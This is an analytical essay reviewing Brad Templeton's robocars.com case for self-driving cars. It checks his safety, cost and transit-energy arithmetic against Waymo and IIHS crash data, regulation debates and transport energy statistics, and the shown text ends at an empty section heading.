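# Brad Templeton's robocars.com and the early case for self-driving cars

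## Who Brad Templeton is and how the robocar essays began

Robocars.com hosts a long series of essays on self-driving cars by Brad Templeton, a Canadian software developer and internet entrepreneur. He published the first in July 2008. Templeton calls a car that can drive itself on ordinary roads, among human drivers, a "robocar", and he argues that robocars would save lives and time, cut energy use and change how cities use their land. Nobody could buy or hire such a car in 2008, and Templeton based his case on a few robot races held in the desert and on a disused air base. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the essays can be compared with real services.

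Templeton worked in software and online publishing before he turned to cars. In *Three and a Half Different Biographies*, he lists a dozen software packages he wrote, most of them in the 1980s. His best-known company was ClariNet, an electronic newspaper that sent wire-service news to subscribers over Usenet, a discussion network older than the web. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the dot-com*, Templeton (2009) dated its public launch to 8 June 1989 and described ClariNet as the first company created to do business on the internet. He sold the company in June 1997 and left a year later.

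Templeton chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns and goes to court for civil liberties online, from 2000 to 2010. He had earlier been a plaintiff in the Supreme Court case that struck down the Communications Decency Act, a US law against indecent material on the internet. When he left the chair, he wrote in *Announcement by Brad Templeton* that he meant to become "a leading evangelist" for robotic transportation, which fairly describes his role in the essays. He then chaired the computing track at Singularity University, a school devoted to fast-changing technologies, until 2017.

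Templeton made the case for self-driving cars before he worked in the industry. He began consulting for Google's self-driving car team, now Waymo, in January 2011, according to the disclaimer he added to *Google Robocars*, and stayed for two years. He has also advised the self-driving vehicle developers Cruise, Zoox and Otto, the laser-sensor maker Quanergy and the delivery-robot company Starship. His biographies do not date the start-up roles, but he says in *Speaking on Robocars* that he advised the chief executives of Cruise and Zoox on founding their companies. The same page advertises him as a keynote speaker who has spoken at more than 100 events.

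Templeton has worked for Waymo, advised its rivals and sold talks on robocars, so he gains income and standing when people believe that robocars are coming. The Google job also limited what he could publish. In *Working on Robocars at Google*, he told readers that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement, would avoid certain areas of technology and would sometimes refrain from commenting on other teams. He also disclosed a long friendship with Google's founders and promised to stay out of EFF board decisions about the company. He disclosed more than most consultants do, but he was still writing as an insider after January 2011. The 2008 text predates the Google job by two and a half years.

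In early 2019 Templeton also began writing for Forbes, at the magazine's invitation. He told his blog readers about it in *New Forbes.com post* (Templeton, 2019). One reader, Adrian Hon, replied that he discounted Forbes.com articles because consultants and executives often used the site to find business. Templeton answered that he would see how it worked out.

### The DARPA contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted trucks that could carry cargo through dangerous places with no soldier aboard, so it offered prize money to teams that could build self-driving vehicles. The first Grand Challenge, in 2004, had a 142-mile course through the Mojave desert, and every entrant failed within the first few miles. In *The Implications of Robot Cars and Taxis*, the main essay of the series, Templeton calls the result "quite disappointing" and notes that most of the vehicles did little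 more than follow GPS.

DARPA ran the race again eighteen months later. Templeton writes that in 2005 five teams built vehicles able to drive a 150-mile desert course. *Toward Robotic Cars*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* from the Stanford side of the contest, gives a 132-mile course and four finishers within the time limit, out of 23 finalists. A fifth vehicle, the truck TerraMax, completed the course after the time limit, which explains Templeton's count. His figure of 150 miles is wrong, about 14 per cent too high. The article appears to be wrong about the prize money, which it gives as $2 million for 2004 and $4 million for 2005. Templeton gives the usual figures of $1 million and $2 million. Neither the count nor the distance hurts his argument, which rests on how much the vehicles had improved between the two races.

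The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that Stanford had fitted with lasers, radar and a camera. The lasers could detect obstacles only up to about 26 metres away, which was too short for the speed Stanley needed. So ten times a second, the software learned the colour and texture of the ground just ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, then searched the camera image for more ground that looked the same. This extended Stanley's range by up to 200 metres and let it travel safely at almost 40 miles an hour. Templeton traces his own "aha" moment to television footage of Stanley overtaking a Carnegie Mellon vehicle and then driving down a winding road beside a ravine.

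A desert track has no cross traffic, and Stanley's sensors pointed only forwards. The Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007 was harder. DARPA held it on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California, and cut 89 applicants to 11 finalists. The robots had to merge, park, pass other cars and take turns at four-way stops, among thirty Ford Tauruses with safety cages and professional drivers. Each team received its list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. By mid-morning almost half the robots were out of the race. Officials stopped TerraMax moments before it would have driven into a building, and later the MIT and Cornell cars bumped sides while trying to share a lane. Six robots finished. Stanford's Junior crossed the line a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but DARPA also scored the robots on how well they followed California's driving rules, and Boss took first place.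 Templeton's account gives the same six finishers and winner.

Templeton tells readers who think robocars are a science-fiction dream that the videos of the contests are a "disproof". The videos do show that a computer can drive a car through traffic. But the traffic was on a closed site, a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed each robot out of its starting chute, and nobody tested what happens when roadworks move a lane. *Toward Robotic Cars*, which advocates the technology as warmly as Templeton does, describes both contests as "far simpler than everyday driving" and the vehicles as "far too unreliable for practical use". Templeton himself grants that they were prototypes and that some made dangerous errors. Six robots finished the November race, but the contests did not show how long it would take to develop a car that the public could trust.

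### The launch in July 2008

Templeton announced the essays on his blog on 24 July 2008, in a post titled *Robocars are the future* and subtitled "My most important essay to date". He put all 33,000 words of the essays online at once. He thought that artificial intelligence in general and nanotechnology would matter more in the long run, but that no other computing project of modest length could do as much good as robocars.

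That same day, Templeton submitted the essays to Slashdot, a news and discussion site popular with programmers. The headline was *Robocars As the Best Way Geeks Can Save the Planet*. He introduced himself as the EFF's chairman and told readers that robocars were "the most compelling thing computer geeks can work on" if they wanted to save the planet.

In the main essay, Templeton rewrites President Kennedy's pledge to land a man on the moon as a national commitment to have a computer drive a man to lunch and return him safely to work "before the next decade is out". He wanted an "Apollo" project. The comparison is odd, because Apollo was a vast government programme and he argues in the same essay that private buyers should pay for nearly everything and that innovation from below beats central planning. He seems to have borrowed Apollo's ambition and deadline but not its method. When a blog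 reader asked that week whether progress would take "a presidential call to action", Templeton pointed instead to the carmakers already putting pieces of the technology into their cars.

The Slashdot story drew 394 comments. A reader called clang_jangle wrote that he had looked for gaping holes in the essays and found no major ones; another pointed out that he had posted this praise five minutes after the story appeared. One commenter said that buses already pick people up and need no parking. Several objections were about living without owning a car. A musician asked where his instruments and change of clothes would go between a gig and the next stop. Templeton, who admits to keeping a camera, a tripod and some junk in his own car, had already proposed lockers that move from one vehicle to the next. He replied that anyone who wanted to own a car still could.

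Other readers questioned the engineering. One warned that a road looks so different in morning and evening light that a vision system may mistake it for another road. Another complained that the DARPA vehicles were prototypes at the edge of what was possible and might never suit mass production. This was the stronger objection, since in 2008 the contest cars were nearly all the evidence Templeton had for driving in traffic with nobody at the wheel. He answered that the intelligence required is modest, because even insects move about in traffic of their own kind, and he called the job "a tractable large project". He wrote that he "could be wrong" about whether engineers could make the cars safe enough for the American public, but that it was "worth trying".

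Privacy was the first worry raised in the comments on the blog post. Jeff Rush, an engineer, feared that every journey would be recorded and that a government could switch off a protester's car. Templeton already had a chapter on the subject, in which he called anonymous hire a hard case because a taxi company will want to trace anyone who wrecks the interior. He suggested, among other remedies, that an insurer could guarantee payment for damage without naming the passenger.

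### The essays and their vocabulary

The index page, *Where Robot Cars (Robocars) Can Really Take Us*, now lists nearly thirty pieces. The first makes the case for robocars. The second, *Roadmap to Robocars*, starts from features already on sale, such as a Lexus that parks itself, and moves through crash-avoiding cars and a supervised autopilot to vehicles that need nobody aboard. A third essay covers the social and legal "roadblocks", and a set of stories describes a week in a robocar world. The transit essays argue that American buses and trains waste more energy than people suppose and that robocars may put an end to them. Shorter pieces deal with parking, accidents, regulation and the downsides.

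Templeton needed names for things that did not exist yet, and several of those names recur throughout. His glossary describes the robocar as the vehicle you get into and tell "Take me home". He expects it to work without special lanes or central control. A robotaxi is a robocar for hire that comes when summoned, usually by phone, and carries its passenger with no human driver. A deliverbot carries only goods.

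A whistlecar drives itself to you empty, and then you take the wheel. The name recalls the Lone Ranger whistling for his horse. In *The Whistlecar Vision*, Templeton gives reasons why it might arrive before the full robocar. An empty car has to be safe enough for everyone around it, but not for passengers. With no impatient occupant, it can keep to quiet streets and stay below about 20 miles an hour, slow enough to stop within the range of short-range sensors. If it meets a situation it cannot handle, a remote operator can take over through its cameras. He concedes that an empty car has nobody inside to ask for help. By February 2009 the word had reached the urban planning press, where Halbur (2009), in *Is The Age of the Robot Car Upon Us?*, explained whistlecars and robocars to readers of Planetizen.

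All four words reflect Templeton's central idea that many of the largest benefits come from what a car can do when it is empty. A car that can travel with nobody inside can deliver itself, park itself and go off to recharge. Sharing then becomes convenient, and people can order a vehicle that fits the trip, which for one person crossing town might be a tiny electric one whose range hardly matters. *Toward Robotic Cars* reaches much the same conclusion, finding "the real potential" in shared cars that drive off to their next customer. A system that steers while a human watches the road may prevent crashes, but it provides none of these other benefits. Neither did Google's early cars, which always carried a person in the driver's seat and a second one watching a laptop.

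### How the pages changed

Much of the text now in the 2008 essays was written later. The main essay gives the distance driven by Google's cars as 700,000 miles as of April 2014, and the index page gives more than 10 million as of 2018. Neither figure can be original, because Google didn't make its project public until October 2010, when its cars had driven 140,000 miles. The index page also has a note that many of the essays are over a decade old and "could use some updating". The revision was uneven. The roadmap still gives the original figure of 45,000 road deaths a year in the United States, while the main essay now gives about 34,000.

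Old reader comments sometimes preserve the original wording of the essays. On 25 July 2008 a reader named Derek quoted the line "But few will buy the Tango today", about a half-width electric car. The sentence now also mentions the Nissan Leaf, which did not go on sale until 2010. The day before Derek's comment, an anonymous reader had objected to the statement that road accidents are the leading cause of death among young adults, arguing that anything can be the leading cause if you choose the categories to suit. Templeton promised more precise numbers. The sentence now ends "among the established categories", but it still lacks the verb that was missing when the reader quoted it.

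## Lives, money and time: the safety argument and the crash record

Templeton's largest claims for robocars concern safety, and he backs them with calculations that readers can check. These calculations come from his main essay, in a version revised in 2014 or later. He writes that road crashes kill about 34,000 people a year in the United States, nearly three times as many as homicide, and 1.2 million worldwide.

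Templeton uses a 2014 estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that crashes cost $871 billion a year. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so crashes cost 29 cents a mile, more than the petrol for most cars. The arithmetic is right, but the $871 billion is uncertain. NHTSA's figure for 2000 was $230 billion, or about 8 cents a mile, and Templeton notes that the agency changed its method in between.

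The time Americans spend driving is worth about as much again. Templeton puts it at 50 billion hours a year at least. He uses an average salary of $37,000 for a 2,000-hour year, or $18.50 an hour, which makes the total $925 billion, and he rounds that to a trillion. He calls the 50 billion hours "my own very rough estimate", and it is almost certainly too low, because driving 3 trillion miles in that time would mean averaging 60 miles an hour, city streets included. In his later essay on regulation, he treats 250,000 miles as about 6,000 hours, or 42 miles an hour. At that speed, the total would be 72 billion hours, worth $1.3 trillion.

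The hourly price errs in the other direction and is too high, since someone who can read or work in a moving car gains something, but probably not a full hour's wage. Templeton grants that some people already use the time for calls and audiobooks, and that others drive for a living. He says the number would still be huge if it were cut in half, which seems fair.

### What a year of delay costs

Near the end of the main essay, Templeton says that a million more people will die for every year of delay in "full deployment". A delay could have this effect even though robocars would arrive gradually and replace hardly any driving in their first year. If a year's delay pushes the whole course of adoption back by a year, every later year has only the robocars that the year before it would have had. Over the decades, the extra deaths add up to the number of lives that robocars would save in one year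 at their final level of adoption.

So the claim holds if robocars end up doing nearly all the driving and almost never kill anyone. If they eventually drive only half the miles and kill 80 per cent fewer people per mile, a year's delay would lead to about 13,600 more deaths in the United States (34,000 × 0.5 × 0.8), spread over many years. That is less than half his figure.

The saving also depends on how dangerous human driving would have been without robocars. In the roadmap, Templeton concedes that human-driven cars with crash avoidance "counter one of the main statements" he has made, because they should reduce deaths on their own. He adds that drivers often respond to safer cars by taking more risks, so it is hard to predict how far deaths would fall.

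### The school of fish test

Templeton expected sceptics to want more than statistics, so he proposed a demonstration. A swarm of robocars would drive around a track while a sceptic in a sports car or a Hummer tried to hit one. If the robocars were good enough, the sceptic would fail, just as a diver can't touch a fish in a school. In another version, the sceptic would walk into the traffic and try to touch a car.

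Templeton explains in *School of Fish Test* how the cars might do this. Each car identifies everything around it and works out where each thing could go, including unlikely places. It then keeps an escape route open. Robocars can drive closer together when each can rely on its neighbour to swerve too.

To illustrate the benefit of fast reactions, Templeton says that a car able to react in 20 milliseconds could follow another at 100 miles an hour with a gap of just 3 feet. His arithmetic is right, since a car at that speed covers 147 feet a second and so travels 2.9 feet before it starts to brake. A human driver, who by his figure takes 750 milliseconds to react, would travel 110 feet.

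But the 3 feet cover only the reaction time, and the calculation assumes that both cars brake equally hard. If the front car slows at 0.8 g, a hard stop on dry road, and the car behind has brakes 10 per cent weaker, the second car needs about 46 feet more to stop. The 20 milliseconds hardly matter by comparison. Templeton acknowledges that a robocar must allow for a leader with better brakes, and says that nobody would want to time it so closely. He also admits that the scheme "breaks down a bit" in dense two-way traffic, where an oncoming car may swerve across, and that a car alongside may turn too sharply for anyone to avoid. For that case he suggests a controlled collision, with airbags on the outside.

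Passing the test would prove that a car can dodge a hostile driver, but the car might still fail to respond correctly when a row of cones closes its lane.

### What the crash record shows

Waymo now publishes the best evidence on whether robocars are safer than people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises Waymo's early results, which covered 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel and showed 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

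Waymo's latest update uses the same methods on 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The company counts all its crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. For human drivers it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

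| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The smallest reduction, 48 per cent, was in rear-end crashes that caused injuries, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

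Waymo chose the method and benefits from the result, so an outside check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024, and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than raising the human numbers. This left 22 per cent of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that counted, in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

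Both studies find Waymo safer than human drivers, but they differ on how often people crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered a wider urban area and a different period, and did not correct for unreported crashes, but a fivefold gap still shows how much the result depends on the benchmark. A deliberately harsh comparison sets Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, including minor injuries, against the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for people in all four cities, and Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but only a very large error would remove it.

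Teoh and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Judging a crash from a short and often censored account is subjective. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3 per cent higher, though that figure is based on just two crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by just as much, which answers most of the objection.

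Another complaint is that average human driving is a poor standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers as well as old cars. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. Templeton's concession about crash-avoiding cars raises the same problem, and there is some evidence on newer cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90 per cent fewer than those from the model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars had narrowed the gap very little, although better crash avoidance may yet do more.

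None of these cars would pass the school of fish test. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of them, and they judged that it was not the main cause in 54. A car waiting at a red light has no gap to swerve into, and its quick reactions can't keep a driver who is looking at a phone from hitting it from behind.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Templeton's argument begins with deaths, but there is little data on them. At his figures of 34,000 deaths in 3 trillion miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as the average American driver, there would still be about a one in five chance of one death or none over that distance. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference, and it does not report deaths separately. Teoh and colleagues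 found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but they would have expected only one at the human rate in their data.

The evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so deaths are probably lower too. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's simulation of its own product.

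### Failures that crash rates miss

Robocars can cause trouble without crashing. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out. In spring 2026, Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Waymo's crash figures include collisions with its stopped cars, but not cases where a stopped car only blocks a street or a fire engine.

A more serious problem arose on freeways in November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another appeared to try to get round a traffic break by the highway patrol. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November until it shows that it has fixed the problem, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent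 hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. It attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists five areas where it had been driving on them. On 30 November the cars were still off the freeways, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

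The ruling does not contradict the crash record, because Waymo's comparison leaves freeways out. People drive into roadworks too, so the incidents alone do not prove that Waymo is worse than a human driver on a freeway. But the incidents do count against two of Templeton's expectations. In the roadmap he calls highway driving "a pretty easy problem" compared with city driving. He also argues, in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, that robocars will not make the same mistake twice, because engineers will fix each fault and send the fix to every car. He repeated the idea in *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018), on the robotics site Robohub, writing that each accident teaches "a way robocars will never have an accident again", though he added that this was not entirely true.

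Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones in May 2026. The company accepted restrictions, made corrections and recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, but it happened again. Templeton allowed for this in the accident essay, where he reports the view that engineers may fix the exact fault and miss its root cause. The same essay says an early robocar might need a person to decide what to do at a construction zone or when a police officer redirects traffic, which are almost exactly the situations Waymo's cars mishandled.

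Templeton's worst fears, described in *When can this happen?*, were "nightmare" events that could scare the public away for a very long time: an intrusion by hackers that hurts large numbers of people, or a cascading failure that wrecks a whole train of closely spaced cars on a highway. He also thought that regular use by terrorists could get robocars banned. Many cars also failed together in San Francisco and Wuhan, but they failed by stopping. Templeton was right to worry about faults that a whole fleet shares, but he seems to have given little thought to milder ones that annoy residents without frightening them.

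### Accidents, the law and the case for light regulation

Templeton never expected perfect safety. He thinks that "everybody will get sued" after the first accidents, but that who pays matters less than people suppose, since the cost always ends up with the people who buy and drive cars. Recordings from the car's sensors will usually show who was at fault. He worries about the size of the awards, and that juries may be frightened. He says in his talks that people don't like being killed by robots and "would rather be killed by drunks". If robocars crash a third as often as people but each crash costs four times as much in court, the total bill goes up by a third. Some lawsuits will also be new, because a passenger asleep in a robocar that hits a tree will probably sue, whereas a driver who falls asleep and hits one sues nobody.

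Templeton prefers to judge robocars against human drivers, accepting some crashes as long as there are far fewer, rather than against lifts, where no injury is acceptable. He argues that waiting for lift-like safety would leave people to die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Waymo cites modelling that supports him, in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers can prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

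From there Templeton argues for very little regulation in *Regulating Robocar Safety*, an essay that readers of his blog were discussing by March 2015. He points out that carmakers sold seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes for years before any rule required them. A company that hurts someone through its own mistake must already pay, and he thinks this is enough to make developers careful. He wants makers to certify their own cars. Regulators can't write a good test, he says, because even the engineers don't know how to prove that a car is safe. Human drivers go about 2 million hours between deaths, so a car would need to drive day and night for over a thousand years to match the hours in which people would have killed five. He adds that once a ban exists, no politician wants to be blamed for lifting it.

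Templeton discloses at the end that Google's car team had been his client, and the policy would have suited the team. He later proposed a slightly tougher one in *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars*, under which makers would pay double damages at first and the multiplier would be phased out over about a decade.

The case for stricter approval starts by questioning Templeton's precedents. An airbag helps a driver whom the state has already tested and licensed, but a robocar replaces that driver. The closer precedent is the driving test, which people must pass before they drive alone. A software fault can also be in thousands of cars at once, whereas a bad driver controls only one. Damages are paid after an injury, and they do little about a blocked street or a near miss with a road crew.

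Self-certification also depends on companies being honest. In October 2015, soon after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, an anonymous reader of Templeton's blog post *Issues in regulating robocars, and the case for a light hand* challenged his claim that large, reputable vendors "have strong motives not to lie on self-certification". Volkswagen was large and reputable, and it had cheated on emissions tests for years.

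Supporters of fast deployment compare robocars with medicine. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who wrote in the New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works too well to withhold, and that driverless cars have reached that point. But a drug trial has independent monitors and patients who agree to take part, and pedestrians gave no such agreement. Most robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes. The good results are Waymo's, and a rule that lets every company certify itself would let competitors benefit from those results without showing that their own cars are safe.

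Rushing self-driving cars onto the road can also delay their adoption. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. A count of the lives lost to slow approval should also take into account the years lost to such crashes.

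Templeton is right that no company can prove its cars safe before they carry passengers, but a regulator does not have to require that proof. It can let a small fleet start, require every company to report its miles and crashes, and allow more cars as the evidence comes in. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes. It also requires them to hold permits, which the DMV can change. Waymo has driven more than half of its driverless miles in California.

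## Energy, parking and public transport: the argument over cities

Robocars could save lives even if they looked like the cars they replaced, but Templeton's claims about energy and cities depend on people using a different kind of vehicle. He explains in several steps why he expects them to do so.

### The right vehicle for the trip

Templeton starts from how people buy cars. In *Study claims robocars increase polution; they could not be more wrong*, a blog post that readers were discussing in November 2018, he estimates that 80 per cent of trips are short and solo. Americans make almost all of these trips in five-seat cars because buyers want one car that will meet every need for the next five years, including the occasional trip with passengers or cargo. He writes in *New design factors for Robot Cars* that almost nobody buys a vehicle that is good only for short solo trips.

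Templeton told Slashdot readers in 2008 that battery weight and cost would stop being a problem, because people who summon a car for each trip can take a small one and don't need to worry about its range. He says in *Self-driving cars good for environment*, an article from the German broadcaster DW, that the vehicle "might be a battery-powered closed-shell tricycle".

Shared cars that park themselves also reduce the land that cities need for parking. In the main essay, Templeton says cities may need no more parking lots "in the distant future". He adds in *Mini roads for robocars* that small vehicles need much cheaper roads. If a robotaxi offers a private door-to-door ride using less energy than a bus, he sees little reason to take the bus outside rush hour.

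All of this depends on operators sending small cars. Templeton expects them to, because he thinks a sedan will cost twice as much to run as a one-person car, though he accepts that a nearby sedan will sometimes be a better choice than a small car far away. But in *Downsides to robocars* he points out that when engines became more efficient, people mostly bought heavier cars with the same mileage, and he imagines some passengers choosing to travel in a vehicle the size of a living room.

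### Cars against buses and trains

Templeton compares vehicles by the energy they use to carry one passenger one mile, measured in British thermal units (BTU). A gallon of petrol holds about 125,000 BTU. *Is green U.S. mass transit a big myth?* reports that the average American car got 23 miles to the gallon, or about 5,500 BTU a mile, and carried 1.57 people, so it used 3,500 BTU per passenger-mile. The average city bus used 4,300 BTU per passenger-mile, according to the update he announced in *Transit energy chart updated from latest DoE book* (2010).

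Buses are inefficient because they carry only nine people on average. They have to run all day to attract riders, and even a packed rush-hour train often goes back nearly empty. Most passengers don't notice the empty trips because most of them ride on the full ones. Templeton estimates that a city bus moves 3,000 pounds of its own weight per passenger with an average load, and 500 pounds when it is packed.

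A light electric vehicle does far better than either. The best electric tricycle on sale got the equivalent of 350 miles per gallon, or about 360 BTU a mile, a tenth of the car's figure. Templeton says the average electric scooter is only about half as efficient. In *The Decline of Mass Transit*, he sets a target of 700 BTU a mile for a small robocar and admits that "nobody has built these vehicles".

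For electricity, he counts the fuel burned at the power station. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) equals 3,412 BTU, but he counts it as 10,339 because generation and transmission waste about two-thirds of the fuel's energy. This is a normal choice, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transit Industry Electric Power and Primary Energy Consumption and Travel* also multiplies by three.

Templeton overstates the energy use of light rail. He gives an average of 7,600 BTU per passenger-mile, twice his figure for cars. The number came from the US Department of Energy, which had made an averaging mistake. Streetsblog's *Department of Energy Gets Basic Math Wrong in its Rail Analysis* (2009) put the correct figure at 3,642, about level with cars. Templeton adopted the wrong number six months after that article. He noticed that it clashed with the department's average for all rail and asked for better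 data, but the number is still on his page.

Templeton also qualifies his comparison. He says taking an existing train is still greener than driving, because the train is running anyway and one more passenger adds almost nothing to its energy use. He wants the averages to guide decisions about what to build. He says transit does "much better" abroad, with Western European systems using 38 per cent as much energy per passenger-mile as American ones, and those in rich Asian cities about a quarter as much. He also acknowledges that cars in cities may carry fewer people than the national average. With 1.2 people, the 2009-era car uses about 4,600 BTU per passenger-mile, slightly more than the bus.

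Newer figures support his case against buses. His main source, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Transportation Energy Data Book*, is now in its 41st edition. The 40th (Davis and Boundy, 2022) puts fuel economy in 2019 at 28.3 miles per gallon for cars and 20.4 for light trucks. Using the same edition, the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Average Per-Passenger Fuel Economy by Travel Mode* gives 43 passenger-miles per gallon for cars, 37 for light trucks, 26 for transit buses and 141 for transit rail. New Geography's *Transportation Energy Costs* points out that newer editions leave out losses at the power station, which raises the rail figure. On Templeton's method, which counts those losses, rail gets about 47. In BTU per passenger-mile, the figures are roughly 2,650 for rail, 2,900 for cars and 4,800 for buses.

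Buses became even less efficient when the pandemic kept passengers away. The American Bus Association Foundation's *Energy Use and Emissions* (2025) lists transit buses at 7,389 BTU per passenger-mile, up from 4,092 in the 2019 edition, because ridership fell much further than fuel use. This resembles Templeton's prediction for the robocar era, when riders leave and transit becomes less green. It also means that early robotaxi passengers who give up a bus will add to energy use, since the bus still runs without them. The same report lists intercity coaches at 710 BTU. Coach operators paid for the report, but a well-filled diesel coach seems to match the target Templeton set for a vehicle that did not yet exist.

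Templeton overstates his case when he claims that small robotaxis will use less energy than even busy European transit. His 2018 post puts the Swiss railways at 206 watt-hours per passenger-mile and Basel's urban trains at 62. A one-person car, at just under 100, uses less than the national railway but more than Basel's trains. Only the tricycle, at 20, or larger robotaxis with nearly every seat taken would use less than the trains in Basel.

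### Road space

Saving energy is only one reason to run a bus. The transit planner Jarrett Walker argues in Human Transit's *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities* that dense cities rely on transit because they are short of space, and that "technology never changes facts of geometry". A bus can hold 60 people and a train hundreds, and a dense city has no room for every traveller to ride in a separate vehicle. He expects driverless taxis to bunch up in the wrong places when demand surges, as shared bicycles do.

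Walker also answers Templeton's figure of nine passengers per bus. Agencies run many routes through thinly populated areas so that people there have some service, knowing that few will ride. Those routes pull down the average, making it a poor guide to how buses perform on crowded streets. In a comment on Walker's post, the traffic engineer Zoltána Dosztál-Connell wrote that at a critical junction in inner London, several full buses carry two or three hundred people through in each 60-to-90-second cycle of the lights, while cars and taxis carry 30 to 50.

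Walker and Templeton disagree less than their titles suggest. Walker says driverless taxis could replace transit in low-density areas, and Templeton makes an exception for very crowded rush hours and expects New York to keep its subway. The hard cases are the cities in between. Readers of Human Transit's *Should Transit Agencies Panic?* (2018) argued about Austin, Texas. One put transit's share of travel there at 4 per cent and said this was too small for its loss to overwhelm the roads. But a city with enough road space overall can still have none to spare on its bus routes. Another reader replied that Guadalupe Street carries about 30,000 vehicles a day, and that two bus routes using it have some 12,000 daily riders between them, though not all of them travel on that street.

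Templeton proposes shared vans for rush hour. In *The Future of Mass/Public Transit*, he describes the commute of an imaginary woman called Ava in 2025. A one-person robocar collects her at home and drives her a kilometre or two to a small lot, where 15 other people arrive within seconds of her. They board a 16-seat van with a door for every row, which runs non-stop to the centre. More small cars wait there to take them the last kilometre. With no driver to pay, an operator can afford many vans instead of a few big buses.

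In *The Decline of Mass Transit*, Templeton says that one lane of 12-seat vans, 1.5 seconds apart, could carry 28,000 people an hour, compared with 40,000 for the best subway lines. His arithmetic is right, since 2,400 vans an hour with 12 seats each provide 28,800 seats. The spacing is also realistic for a freeway, since he estimates that an ordinary lane already carries 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. But he assumes that the vans are full and never stop. If they are three-quarters full, the lane carries 21,600 people an hour. If it also has traffic lights that are red half the time, it carries about 10,800.

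The last kilometre is a bigger problem. If 28,800 people an hour reach the centre and each gets into a one-person car, eight cars have to leave the transfer lots every second. At 2,000 cars an hour per lane, they would fill about 14 lanes. Some vans would go straight to a large office, and some people would share or walk, but Walker's argument about geometry applies in full to everyone else. It also applies to the vans, because by Templeton's own figures three freeway lanes could carry 170,000 people an hour in 16-seat vans and 420,000 in 40-seat buses.

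Templeton writes that people would choose vans mainly if road use were charged for, or if fuller vehicles got rush-hour slots first. Either policy is sensible, but a city could introduce it for today's buses. Without such a policy, a commuter who can afford a private robotaxi has little reason to share.

### Empty cars and extra travel

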